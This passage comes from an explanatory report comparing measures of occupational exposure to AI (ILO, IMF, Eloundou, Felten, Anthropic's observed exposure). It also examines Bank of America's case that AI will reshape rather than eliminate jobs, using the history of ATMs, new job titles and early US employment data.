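|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Specialists' views of what AI can do, sometimes combined with ratings by online workers | A score or probability for each occupation | Experts may misjudge progress |
| Patents | The text of AI patents and of task descriptions | A score for how much the two overlap | Many patents never become products, and many AI systems have no patent |
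| Generative AI | Task descriptions and a question to a language model | A rating for each task, averaged by occupation | The model may overrate its own abilities |

The best-known measure based on expert judgment is Frey and Osborne's, from 2017. Machine-learning specialists judged whether machines could take over some occupations entirely, and Frey and Osborne trained a program on those answers to estimate the probability for every other occupation.

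Felten, Raj and Seamans based their 2021 index on human abilities instead. They used expert assessments of progress in ten applications of AI, such as image recognition. Online workers rated how closely each application was related to abilities such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. An occupation scores high if it depends heavily on abilities closely related to AI. The index ranks occupations but has no natural cutoff above which a job counts as exposed.

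To measure exposure, Webb (2020) identified AI patents by keywords such as "neural network", extracted verb-noun pairs from their titles and looked for the same pairs in task descriptions. If many patent titles mention diagnosing disease, for example, occupations with that task score higher.

The brief places both ILO indexes in the generative AI group, alongside the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, although the 2025 index also uses workers' and experts' judgements.

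Researchers must also decide whether to rate whole occupations, their tasks or the abilities they require, as Nurski and Ruer explained in a study for the think tank Bruegel (2024). In *AI @ work*, a presentation for the Centre for European Policy Studies, Nurski (2025) used primary school teachers to compare ratings of tasks and abilities. Teaching relies on speaking, listening and writing, which language models do well, so a measure based on abilities tends to rate it as highly exposed. In a 2023 version of the Felten index that focused on language models, college teachers of English, foreign languages, history and law all ranked near the top. A measure based on tasks also reflects what teachers do with those abilities. In the ILO's 2023 index, GPT-4 gave maintaining discipline in a primary school an exposure score of only 0.15.

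### What the IMF and Eloundou estimates count

The IMF used the Felten index and counted an occupation as exposed if its score was above the median for all occupations. This rule classes about half of all occupations as exposed, whatever AI can do. The share of jobs exposed then depends on how many people work in those occupations. The IMF's share was about 60% in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries, compared with the ILO's 34% and 11%. If the IMF had counted only the top quarter of occupations, its figures would have been much lower.

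The IMF also considered whether AI was more likely to help or replace people in exposed jobs. The European Training Foundation explains that judges and doctors are highly exposed, but society is unlikely to let AI make their decisions unsupervised. Clerical workers are also highly exposed but have much less of this protection. The ILO based its 2023 classes only on task scores, so the two organisations can describe the same job as open to augmentation for different reasons.

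Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task gets full credit if the model could do this alone and, in the usual version, half credit if it would need extra software. The researchers published six versions of the scores, three based on human ratings and three on a language model's ratings, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) explains in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). Within each set of three, the versions differ only in how much credit they give to tasks that need extra software.

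Mouchel and colleagues calculated how much this credit matters by using the GPT-4 ratings to count US workers in occupations that scored above 0.5.

| Credit for tasks that need extra software | Workers in exposed occupations | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 4% |
| Half | 36.2 million | 28% |
| Full | 74.1 million | 57% |

The right row depends on whether the reader wants to know what a chatbot can speed up today (the first row) or what companies could eventually build (the last), so more evidence about AI would not settle the choice. The same change has a smaller effect in Mouchel and colleagues' own 2026 scores, which put fewer tasks in the group that needs extra software. There it raises the total from 8.6 million to 45 million workers.

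### Potential exposure and recorded use

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) measured "observed exposure" by combining records of how people already use Claude with the older ratings of what language models could do.

According to Mouchel and colleagues, a task scores above zero only if Anthropic recorded at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for it and Eloundou and colleagues scored it at least 0.5. Tasks that qualify score between 0.5 and 1, and they score higher the more often people hand them over to Claude instead of doing them with its help. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by the estimated time each task takes.

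Suppose an analyst spends 40% of the week writing reports, 30% checking data and 30% answering clients' questions. The older ratings give all three tasks full credit, so the analyst scores 1. Under observed exposure, writing reports gets 0.9 because people often have Claude write whole reports. Checking data gets 0.5 because people use Claude only for advice on it, and answering clients' questions gets 0 because the records contain too few such uses. The analyst's observed exposure is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.51.

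For computer and mathematical occupations, potential exposure is 94% but observed exposure is 33%, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Own Research Maps AI Job Displacement*.

A task can qualify with 100 uses, whether they come from a large part of an occupation or a handful of people, so the 33% does not mean that a third of these workers use AI or that AI does a third of their work. The BLS points out that such records do not directly show whether people in a particular occupation used AI at work. For example, a student and an accountant could ask Claude for help with the same spreadsheet.

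Observed exposure can also be too low. Lawyers may use specialised legal software that does not appear in Anthropic's records. And if GPT-4 rated a task as unexposed in 2023, the task scores zero no matter how often people now use Claude for it. Microsoft researchers built a similar measure from conversations with the company's Copilot assistant, but also considered how often Copilot succeeded and how much of the work it could do.

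The main measures differ in nearly every part of the definition:

| Measure | Meaning of exposure | Technology | Countries | When a job counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO, 2025 | AI could technically do or support some of the tasks | Generative AI | World | It is in one of the four gradients | 24% of jobs |
| IMF, 2024 | AI is related to the abilities the job needs | AI in general | World | Its score is above the median | Almost 40% of jobs |
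| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | A language model could halve the time tasks take | Language models and software built on them | United States | Its score is above 0.5, in Mouchel and colleagues' count | 4%, 28% or 57% of workers |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021 | AI is related to the abilities the job needs | Ten applications of AI | United States | No cutoff | A ranking |
| Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026 | People already use AI for the tasks | Claude | United States | No cutoff | A score, such as 33% for computer and mathematical work |

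### Whether paediatricians are exposed

The rules can matter a lot for a single occupation. General paediatricians, for example, score 0.48 in the GPT-4 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, just below the cutoff of 0.5.

| Ratings and credit for extra software | Cutoff | Score | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in 2023, half credit | 0.5 | 0.48 | No |
| GPT-4 in 2023, half credit | 0.4 | 0.48 | Yes |
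| GPT-4 in 2023, full credit | 0.5 | Up to 0.96 | Very probably |
| Mouchel and colleagues in 2026, half credit | 0.5 | 0.05 | No |

The score in the third row depends on how much of the 0.48 comes from tasks that need extra software. If all of it does, giving those tasks full credit doubles the score to 0.96. The score would stay below 0.5 only if almost none of it did, which is unlikely because GPT-4 rated 41% of all tasks in the US database as needing extra software or the ability to process images, and only 13.5% as ones a language model could speed up alone.

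The fourth row is based on more capable AI than the others but has by far the lowest score. Mouchel and colleagues told their models to divide each task into steps and base the rating on the steps that take most of the time. AI might write up a child's appointment quickly, but that would not halve its length if the doctor spends most of it examining the child and talking to the parents. The score for court reporters fell even further, from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals, who work mostly with documents, rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

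By the IMF's method, doctors are highly exposed but relatively well protected from replacement. Depending on the measure it used, a newspaper could accurately describe paediatricians as exposed, unexposed, or exposed but fairly safe.

### Where the measures agree

The ILO's brief draws on a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), who compared older measures of automation with newer ones designed for AI. The older ones mostly gave low-paid jobs higher exposure scores. The correlation between exposure and wages was −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's measure, where −1 would mean that exposure always falls as pay rises. The correlations were positive for all the newer measures, including 0.54 for the Felten index, 0.42 for the Eloundou ratings and 0.28 for the ILO's 2023 index. Business, finance and computing occupations rank high in most of the newer measures.

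The ILO's correlation is probably lower because clerical work, which is at the top of its scale, tends to pay less than professional work.

*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) found that the ILO's 2025 scores were also highly correlated with the American Eloundou ratings, across both occupations and countries. The ILO's lower headline figure therefore does not come from an unusual view of which jobs AI affects. But some of that agreement could come from shared mistakes, as with the language models discussed earlier.

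The measures differ more on which jobs are most exposed. The Felten index rates managers, analysts and lawyers among the most exposed. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) found that current AI comes closest to matching the demands of administrative work and routine information processing, and is furthest from matching those of jobs that require complex decisions, responsibility and an understanding of other people. The OECD's results are closer to the ILO's ranking, which has clerks at the top and many professionals in the lower gradients.

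*Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), from the European Commission's research centre, also updates the ability-based approach. It links 352 tests of AI to 14 cognitive abilities and 127 occupations, covering 2008 to 2024, and gives more weight to tests that appear more often in AI research. This weighting helps track where the field is heading, but researchers may study an ability intensively because AI is still bad at it.

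Lewandowski and colleagues, in *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025), adapted the Felten index to surveys of what people do at work, so that the same occupation can have different scores in different countries. They found that exposure rises markedly with economic development. Even within the European Union, about 95% of office clerks in Spain, Austria and Sweden use digital devices for at least half of their working time, compared with 61% in Greece and Romania, according to a survey cited by the European Training Foundation.

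In August 2026, the BLS combined five existing measures of exposure. It converted each occupation's score on each measure into a percentile rank, so that an occupation at 0.90 scores higher than 90% of the others. For each occupation, it then took the median of three measures of potential exposure (Felten, Eloundou and a similar one by Eisfeldt and colleagues) and the median of the two based on use of Claude and Copilot. A program used the two medians to sort 831 occupations into four classes, from low to very high exposure.

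With percentile ranks, nobody has to decide how much AI must be able to do before a job counts as exposed, but the ranks don't show the overall level of exposure. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, all the ranks would stay the same. The BLS says its classes only compare occupations with one another. It also warns that all three measures of potential exposure are based on AI no more capable than the systems of mid-2023.

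Estimates differ most in the overall level of exposure, even when researchers use the same question and the same tasks. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had several AI models apply the Eloundou rating rules to identical task descriptions. Average exposure was 3.6 times as high with one model as with another. In an article about the research, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin reported that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51%. The British scores discussed earlier varied between models in the same way.

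### Exposure as an early warning

The ILO says exposure measures "should not be used to forecast job losses". They leave out both the obstacles to adoption described earlier and whether lower costs would increase demand for the work. If AI lets an accountant prepare twice as many tax returns, the firm may need fewer accountants, or it may cut its prices and find more clients, but the exposure score is the same in both cases.

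The scores also don't capture effects on neighbouring occupations. The brief describes a network in which occupations are linked if they involve similar work. Exposed occupations such as accountants, paralegals and financial analysts have many close links to other jobs, while manual and care jobs have fewer. If accountants lose work, some may apply for jobs in auditing or compliance, which would increase competition there even if AI could do little of that work. A count like the 838 million leaves out people affected only through this competition.

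An exposure measure can arguably be useful without being a forecast. Employment statistics show job losses only after they happen, when it may be too late to help people retrain. The ILO itself recommends using exposure as an early warning of where work may change, together with data on employment, pay and actual use of AI. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* also describes the scores as valuable while reliable public data are lacking, but identifies limits to their use in policymaking.

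For a government deciding which occupations to survey first, the ranking of occupations matters more than whether 24% or 40% of jobs are exposed. The highest-ranked occupations should be the ones most likely to change, and the evidence that they are is mixed. The economist Gad Levanon compared the Felten and Eloundou scores with recent US employment data. One of the two scores had a correlation of +0.28 with employment growth, meaning that more exposed occupations tended to grow slightly faster. Clerical and sales jobs fell sharply, while much professional and managerial work grew more quickly.

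This pattern is a problem for anyone who treats all exposed jobs as equally threatened, but less so for the ILO's 2025 index, whose gradients separate most clerical jobs from many professional ones. However, one comparison cannot show that AI caused it, and clerical employment in the United States was already shrinking before generative AI.

The choice of ratings can change a study's findings on job losses. When Yin and colleagues compared exposure with employment in US counties, one AI model's ratings gave a statistically significant negative relationship, while another's gave a positive one that could have been due to chance. Yin recommends publishing a range of plausible estimates instead of a single number.

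Some newer frameworks add information that exposure scores leave out. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU*, which follows an American version from April 2026, combines exposure with how far a job needs a human and how much demand would grow if the work became cheaper. This is a more sensible basis for deciding whom to help first, but both additions require more judgements about each occupation. OpenAI says its categories are not forecasts either.

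## The bank's case that AI will change jobs more than remove them

Exposure scores describe what AI could technically do, so Bank of America's economists needed a separate argument to conclude that most exposed jobs will survive. They drew it from economic theory and the history of earlier technologies. As Bank of America Institute and Lichtenberg present it, the argument has four steps:

1. AI takes over some of the tasks in a job and leaves the rest to people.
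2. Higher productivity makes goods and services cheaper and raises incomes, so people buy more and employers need more workers.
3. New occupations appear, as they did after earlier technologies.
4. Workers can move into the changed and new jobs if training and government policy keep pace.

If one step in the bank's argument fails, the others can partly make up for it. If AI eliminated an occupation, higher spending elsewhere and new occupations could still provide jobs for its workers. But those jobs would help only people who could learn to do them, so the optimistic case always depends on workers being able to adapt.

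### Tasks and whole jobs

The bank expects most of the change to happen within occupations. A marketing specialist, in the Institute's example, might leave first drafts and data analysis to AI and spend more time on strategy. Some jobs could merge as AI takes over their routine parts, and new specialisms could form around AI. The economists think people will keep the work that involves judgement, accountability and dealing with other people.

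However, some technologies have removed nearly a whole occupation. Between 1920 and 1940, the American telephone monopoly AT&T introduced mechanical switching one city at a time. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, cite research showing that a city's telephone operator jobs fell by 50% to 80% within a decade of the change.

Vanguard's chief economist, Schickling (2026), broadly agrees with the bank in *Vanguard Chief Economist* but makes an exception for occupations built around a very narrow set of activities, such as operating a switchboard. In the ILO's 2025 index, the nearest equivalents are the roughly 116 million jobs in Gradient 4, the highest exposure level. The bank's claim about tasks is therefore much more likely to hold for a marketing specialist than for a data entry clerk.

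Several of the bank's historical examples are weaker than they appear. According to Lichtenberg, the economists wrote that word processors moved clerical workers into coordination and communication. That may be true of many former typists, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counts only 40,400 people employed as word processors and typists in the United States and expects the number to fall by about a third, to 26,500, over a decade.

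The economists also pointed out that the country still has 15 to 16 million retail workers, about as many as in the 1990s, despite online shopping. The workforce has grown since then, so retail's share of it has shrunk. Their last example is Excel, which they say expanded accounting departments. Accounting did grow after the spreadsheet arrived, but the economy was growing too, and the example does not show how much of accounting's growth was due to spreadsheets.

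### Cash machines, phones and bank tellers

The bank relies most on the example of the automated teller machine (ATM). The United States had about 31 ATMs per million people in 1975 and 1,135 by 2000. A transaction cost a bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller. These figures come from *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, in which the essayist David Oks (2026) disputes the story's usual lesson.

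The economist James Bessen gave the standard account in *Toil and Technology* (2015). The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time selling loans and other services.

The Institute says total teller employment increased as a result, but Bessen's figures do not quite show this. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 people, while 143 branches with 13 each employ 1,859, or 7% fewer. National employment could have moved differently from these urban averages. Oks thinks it rose, and Schickling calls it broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. The government was also loosening the rules on where banks could open branches, so the ATM's lower costs do not fully explain why the jobs survived.

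After 2010 the number of tellers fell steeply. The official figures come from two series, which are not strictly comparable with each other.

| Year | US tellers | Series |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 607,960 | Survey of employers |
| 2010 | 560,000 | Employment projections |
| 2011 | 544,150 | Survey of employers |
| 2025 | 339,200 | Employment projections |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 | Employment projections |

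The Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of tellers for 2025, given in *Tellers*, is 39% below its count for 2010. Oks reports a larger fall, from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022, but he includes only full-time tellers.

Oks blames the smartphone for the decline in teller jobs. ATMs did part of a teller's work within the existing branch system, whereas banking apps removed most reasons to visit a branch. The share of customers who banked mainly at branches fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025, according to Schickling. Bank of America's example leaves out this shift away from branches, although the bank closed about 40% of its own between 2008 and 2025.

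The timing does not fit Oks's explanation perfectly. He writes that teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, shows a fall of about 10% between its May 2007 and May 2011 editions, when mobile banking was still new. The financial crisis and online banking on computers probably explain some of that fall. Mobile banking is still the most convincing explanation for the long decline that followed.

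The Bureau of Labor Statistics greatly underestimated the threat that online and mobile banking posed to tellers' jobs. In its projections for 2010 to 2020, it wrote that these services would reduce demand for tellers, yet it expected the number of tellers to rise slightly, to 567,300.

Oks concludes that "it is paradigm replacement, not task automation, that actually displaces workers". He uses "paradigm" to mean a whole way of organising an activity, such as banking through branches. His claim is too strong as a general rule, because AT&T's switches automated the operators' main task within the existing telephone system and most of the operators' jobs still disappeared. But his argument does reveal a problem with the bank's forecast.

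The bank's economists expect AI to follow the path of electricity. Factory owners first used electric motors to power their old layouts and only later redesigned the factories around them. The economists think companies will likewise add AI to existing workflows first, then make larger productivity gains when they reorganise teams and processes. If Oks is right, that reorganisation will also bring most of the job losses. Schickling wrote in August 2026 that AI was still closer to the ATM phase than to the mobile banking phase. Stable employment so far would therefore fit both the bank's optimism and Oks's warning.

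### When cheaper work leads to more work

In the ATM example, the effect on jobs depends on how much more customers buy when a service becomes cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose lawyers review 1,000 contracts a year and each takes 10 hours. AI cuts the time to five hours, and competition forces law firms to halve their prices. If labour is their only cost, the change in total hours depends on the price and the elasticity, *e*:

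*New hours* ÷ *old hours* = (*new price* ÷ *old price*)¹⁻ᵉ

| Elasticity | Contracts reviewed | Total hours | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 10,000 | – |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 7,070 | −29% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 10,000 | None |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 14,140 | +41% |

Employment rises only if the elasticity is above 1. In this example, each review takes half as many hours, so customers have to buy more than twice as many reviews for employment to rise.

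Firms also have to pass on their savings. If they cut prices by only a quarter and keep the rest of the savings as profit, an elasticity of 1.5 raises the number of contracts to about 1,540. The lawyers then work about 7,700 hours, 23% fewer than before, even though the elasticity is the same as in the last row of the table.

Demand has sometimes grown enough to outweigh large savings in labour. During the 19th century, power looms removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet Bessen notes that the number of factory weaving jobs increased. Since each yard took one-fiftieth of the labour, factory output must have grown about fifty-fold or more. Cloth had been expensive, and many people wanted more than they could afford. The job count leaves out people who had woven by hand at home.

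Automation's boost to employment tends to fade. Bessen's model in VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment* starts with high prices and many people who cannot afford a product. Early price cuts bring in many new customers, so demand is elastic and employment rises. Once most people have as much as they want, further price cuts reduce employment. He found that the model closely fitted the history of textiles, steel and cars.

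AI's effect on office jobs depends largely on how much unmet demand remains for each kind of work. Many small businesses sign contracts without a lawyer because they cannot afford one, so cheaper legal advice might attract many customers. But a company that has to file one set of annual accounts still needs only one if the price halves. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects professional services to expand as they become cheaper. That is a reasonable guess for some services, but an average for all office work would hide large differences.

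The bank's economists argue that customers who save money on one thing will spend it on others, and that richer households will buy more labour-intensive services such as nursing, elder care and education. These jobs have little exposure to AI, and ageing populations will need more of them anyway. The argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on every exposed occupation growing as cloth weaving did. But a redundant payroll clerk may not want to become a carer or be able to afford the drop in pay.

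### Whether 60% of today's jobs are new since 1940

According to Lichtenberg, the bank's central argument is that 60% of the jobs in the United States today did not exist in 1940. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2023) gives the same figure for a narrower claim, estimating that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau added to its index after 1940.

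The index lists about 35,000 occupational titles. Census staff use it to sort the descriptions people write on their forms into a few hundred broad occupations. When staff repeatedly see a description that does not fit, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to become a new title. The researchers compared successive editions of the index and discarded titles that were only reworded.

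Many of the new titles are specialised forms of older work. The Census Bureau added mental-health counselors in 1970, fingernail technicians in 2000 and sommeliers in 2010. People did these jobs earlier, but there were too few such workers for the index to list the jobs separately. Other titles, such as wind turbine technician, reflect new technology more directly.

The looser wording predates the bank's report. In 2024, the investment firm Apollo replaced "job titles" with "occupations" in its chart *60% of today's workers are employed in occupations that didn't exist in 1940*. That change makes solar panel electrician sound like an entirely new occupation, when it is a branch of an old trade.

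The 60% figure is also an approximation, because the Census Bureau does not publish the number of people with each title. If an occupation has 200 titles and 10 are new, the method assumes that 5% of its workers have new titles. The true share could be much smaller if most people still do the older kinds of work.

In their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues read what people had written about their jobs in confidential survey records. They found that 18.3% of workers between 2011 and 2023 had job titles introduced since 1970. Under the older method, the share would have been about one in three.

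If the older method overstated the share since 1940 by the same proportion, the 60% would fall to about 33%. The correction should probably be smaller, for two reasons. The older method assumes that a new job title gains its full share of workers at once, an error that matters most for recent titles. The researchers also describe their direct count as conservative. The true figure seems likely to be between a third and 60%, but nobody has yet done a direct count for the whole period.

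Even 60% would be a slow change, because it means new job titles gained an average of less than one percentage point of employment a year from 1940 to 2018. The history shows that an economy can create a lot of new work over a lifetime, but that is little help to someone who loses a job to AI and needs another within months.

The same research also suggests that new work will not necessarily follow if companies use AI mainly to replace people, which the headline figure does not show. Autor and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations. They counted inventions resembling what an occupation produces as augmentation, and those resembling the tasks its workers perform as automation. New job titles tended to appear where there was more augmentation, but automation did not lead to new ones. Automation also reduced demand for labour more strongly after 1980 than before,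 while augmentation's positive effect on demand did not grow to match. The researchers caution that their measures are too rough to settle this last point.

### Who gets the new jobs

The bank's economists say results will depend more on skills and institutions than on exposure. They cite an International Monetary Fund finding that about one in 10 job advertisements in advanced economies, and one in 20 in emerging ones, now lists a new skill, often in AI or information technology.

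New work is spread unevenly among the people who need it. Workers under 30 are the most likely to have new job titles, and those aged 55 to 64 are the least likely. Autor and colleagues also found that people with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to have them than similar people with only a high school education, a large gap given that the average for all workers is 18.3%. These patterns are bad news for the older clerical workers who already have the most trouble changing jobs. More encouragingly, women were more likely than similar men to have new titles.

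Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since then, graduates have mostly found new work in the professions, while people without a degree have increasingly found it in lower-paid health and personal services. A clerk who loses a job today may therefore have to choose between years of study and a pay cut.

New skills can pay well at first. Workers in job titles introduced between 2000 and 2018 earned nearly 5% more than similar workers in titles that existed by 1970. The advantage was under 2% for titles from the 1980s and 1990s, and it had disappeared for those from the 1970s. The Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026) attributes the pattern to scarcity, with the extra pay shrinking as more people learn the skill. Workers who retrain late could miss most of the extra pay.

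Training has been slow to catch up with earlier technologies. Bessen writes that factory wages stagnated for decades during the Industrial Revolution, until training and technical skills became standardised. More recently, the best-paid graphic designers taught themselves to design for the web and then for phones, while pay for the typical designer barely changed. Employers had little reason to teach skills that might soon be obsolete or that workers could take to a competitor.

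### AI agents as workers

The bank's main reservation about this argument is agentic AI, which can coordinate workflows and schedule work as well as help with single tasks. The economists describe the generative AI of 2023 and 2024 as a tool for workers, but they describe agents as "AI as worker itself". They expect agents to spread faster than the earlier tools and to automate entire chains of tasks.

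This weakens the first step of their argument, which assumes that a person will remain to do whatever AI cannot. It also makes the ILO's scores harder to interpret, because an average of task scores doesn't reflect how the tasks fit together.

Scoring a job by its listed tasks can make the score too low. Suppose one payroll clerk collects timesheets, another checks them and a manager approves the payments. They spend much of the day sending reminders, making corrections and passing files along. An AI agent that ran the whole process would do the listed tasks and also remove many of these handovers. A company might also redesign the process to eliminate some tasks. Like the index's low scores for typewriter mechanics, a low score for counting banknotes would have been correct but would have missed the effect of mobile banking on tellers.

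A score can also be too high, because errors accumulate over a long chain of steps. If an agent gets each of 10 steps right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated, it completes all 10 correctly only about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore turn an assistant that needs constant checking into one that can work mostly alone, while barely changing the score for each task.

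Lichtenberg describes agents that can rewrite codebases and run entire workflows, and the bank's economists thought 2026 might be the year one person could do the work of several teams. Even Mouchel and colleagues' 2026 scores, which assumed an agentic system, rated tasks one at a time. A better test would give an agent a complete process, such as a month's payroll, and measure how much human time the process still required.

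The economists also see a benefit in what they call the "one person company". If agents make it cheap to start a business, many more people may do so. But if a one-person company takes customers from a firm with 10 employees, nine more one-person companies would have to appear to keep the number of jobs level.

### What the bank's analysts expected for 2026

The bank also asked its own stock analysts who cover American companies whether AI would affect headcount at those companies in 2026, and 33 answered in November 2025. The numbers of analysts in the table are calculated from the percentages that the Institute published.

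| Expected effect on headcount in 2026 | Share | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Modestly lower | 52% | 17 |
| Significantly lower (5% or more) | 0% | 0 |
| Higher, partly because of AI's effect on profits | 6% | 2 |
| Little effect | 42% | 14 |

The analysts' answers fit the bank's view that change will be gradual, since none of them expected job cuts of 5% or more. They fit less well with the idea that AI will increase employment, since 17 of the 19 analysts who expected a noticeable effect predicted fewer jobs.

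The survey is small and reports analysts' opinions rather than employers' plans. It covers a single year and only publicly traded companies, so it would miss jobs that AI creates at new businesses or in other parts of the economy. The analysts answered before most of the developments in AI agents that worried the bank's economists in spring 2026.

The bank's equity strategists estimated that industries with potential uses for AI, including information technology services and logistics, provide about a quarter of American jobs. This figure is unrelated to the ILO's estimate of one in four jobs worldwide. The strategists counted everyone in an industry, so their figure includes a warehouse loader at a logistics company even if AI has no use in that job.

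### Who receives the gains

Lichtenberg contrasts the bank's optimism with the work of Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics. Acemoglu warns that the productivity gains from AI will go mainly to those who own the technology, rather than to most workers, unless AI creates new tasks for people on a large scale.

Daron Acemoglu's reasoning comes from a model he developed with Pascual Restrepo, which treats production as a set of tasks done by either people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, so a larger share of income goes to the machines' owners. New tasks that require people have the opposite effect. Whether workers' share of national income rises or falls therefore depends on which process is faster.

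Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and workers receive 60% of it, or $60 billion. AI then raises output by 10%, to $110 billion, but lowers the workers' share to 54%. Workers' total income falls slightly, to $59.4 billion, while owners' income rises from $40 billion to $50.6 billion.

A fall of that size is realistic. US workers' share of national income has dropped by about six percentage points, or 10%, since the early 2000s, according to Autor and colleagues. Most of the fall came before generative AI, and the share has risen at times, so a further decline is not inevitable.

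The figures show a gap in the bank's theory. Its economists say that productivity growth does not reduce the total demand for labour unless overall demand is fixed. They are right that the amount of work to do isn't fixed. But demand for labour keeps pace with productivity only if workers' share of income holds steady. Even if people want ever more goods and services, companies may find it cheaper to produce them with machines.

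### The bank's policy proposals

The bank's economists recognise the problem and want governments to make sure workers share in the gains. Lichtenberg lists four measures from the April report: help with retraining, wage insurance, better unemployment benefits and tax reform. The economists are particularly concerned about mid-career workers whose skills may become obsolete.

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one. If a clerk who earned $45,000 found work at $35,000, a scheme covering half the difference would pay $5,000 a year, usually for a limited time. This would help someone who moved from an office job into care work, but a person who found no job would need unemployment benefits instead. Lichtenberg cites an earlier *Fortune* report that nearly 75% of American workers displaced by AI will not collect those benefits.

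Public funding for retraining makes sense if employers are reluctant to pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere. But it depends on predicting which skills will still be useful when the course ends, and an AI agent may learn to do the new work before the student does.

The bank's public report mentions only "appropriate fiscal tools", without specifying which taxes should change. Lichtenberg describes two ideas from the technology industry that are more specific. The investor Vinod Khosla proposed taxing capital gains at the same rate as ordinary income and using the money to end federal income tax for people earning less than $100,000. OpenAI suggested relying less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on corporate income and capital gains. It warned that if AI replaces a large amount of paid work, the payroll taxes that fund programmes such as Social Security could collapse.

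The Institute also wants governments to encourage companies to use AI in "responsible and inclusive" ways instead of only to cut costs. This would be hard to enforce, because the same software can help a team do more work or let a company shrink the team, and managers may not decide which until after they buy it.

Apart from that guidance, the proposals mainly help workers after AI has changed the job market. They do little to create work for people to move into, though some evidence suggests governments can. During the Second World War, the US government commissioned large factories around the country. Stone Center reports that by 1950 the share of workers with new job titles was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties with these factories than in similar counties without them. There had been no difference in 1940. The effect was small compared with the national average of 7.2%, but the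 factories gave local people new skills and somewhere to use them.

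## What employment and pay data show so far

By late 2026, most studies had found no overall fall in employment in the jobs most exposed to AI. Several had found that employers were hiring fewer young people for those jobs, though researchers disagree about how much of that decline AI caused. There is less evidence on pay, and it is more contradictory.

Most of the studies compare what happened to more exposed and less exposed jobs after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, so anything else that affected offices more than building sites or hospitals in those years can look like an effect of AI.

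### Total employment

In August 2026, Bank of America economist Stephen Juneau ran a test of this kind, ranking 206 US industries by exposure with the Felten index instead of the ILO's. Employment in the most exposed group of industries had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release, while employment in the least exposed group had grown by about 2%. Across all 206 industries, however, exposure and job growth were almost uncorrelated. The fullest public account of the test is Zhao's *AI带来美国“就业末日”？*, written for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

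Both results can be true, because comparing the two extremes leaves out every industry in between, and a few large industries can determine the result. Juneau thought the flat group might partly reflect overhiring after 2019, when many of its industries expanded too fast. He also found no clear link between exposure and total hours worked, so firms did not seem to be cutting hours instead of jobs.

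He then compared labour demand (filled jobs plus vacancies) with the Census Bureau's survey of how many businesses use AI. The figures cover January to June 2026.

| US sector | Businesses using AI | Change in labour demand |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 42.1% | −1.9% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 37.7% | +1.2% |
| Finance and insurance | 34.8% | −1.1% |
| Education | 34.6% | Roughly none |
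| Manufacturing | 17.9% | None |
| Construction | 12.3% | +0.9% |

Information and finance fit the idea that firms are using AI to hold down labour costs. Professional services firms use AI nearly as much as information firms but wanted more workers, which does not fit that idea.

Industry totals can hide AI's effects on particular jobs. If a bank stopped hiring trainee analysts and recruited the same number of engineers, total employment in the industry would not change. Other trends can also look like effects of AI. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) found weaker employment at existing workplaces in one of its industry comparisons, but attributed this to trends in retail, wholesale and information relative to health care and construction.

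Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, used the same index as Juneau and found slightly worse results. Davis's *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* reported that employment had fallen by 1% since late 2022 in the most exposed tenth of US sectors, while total employment had grown by about 2.5%. That group is narrow, and the technology industry probably accounts for much of its decline, since employment in computer systems design fell by 5%.

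In April 2026, Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng estimated that AI had reduced US employment by a net 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*). By her estimate, AI eliminated about 25,000 jobs a month by replacing workers and added about 9,000 by making others more productive.

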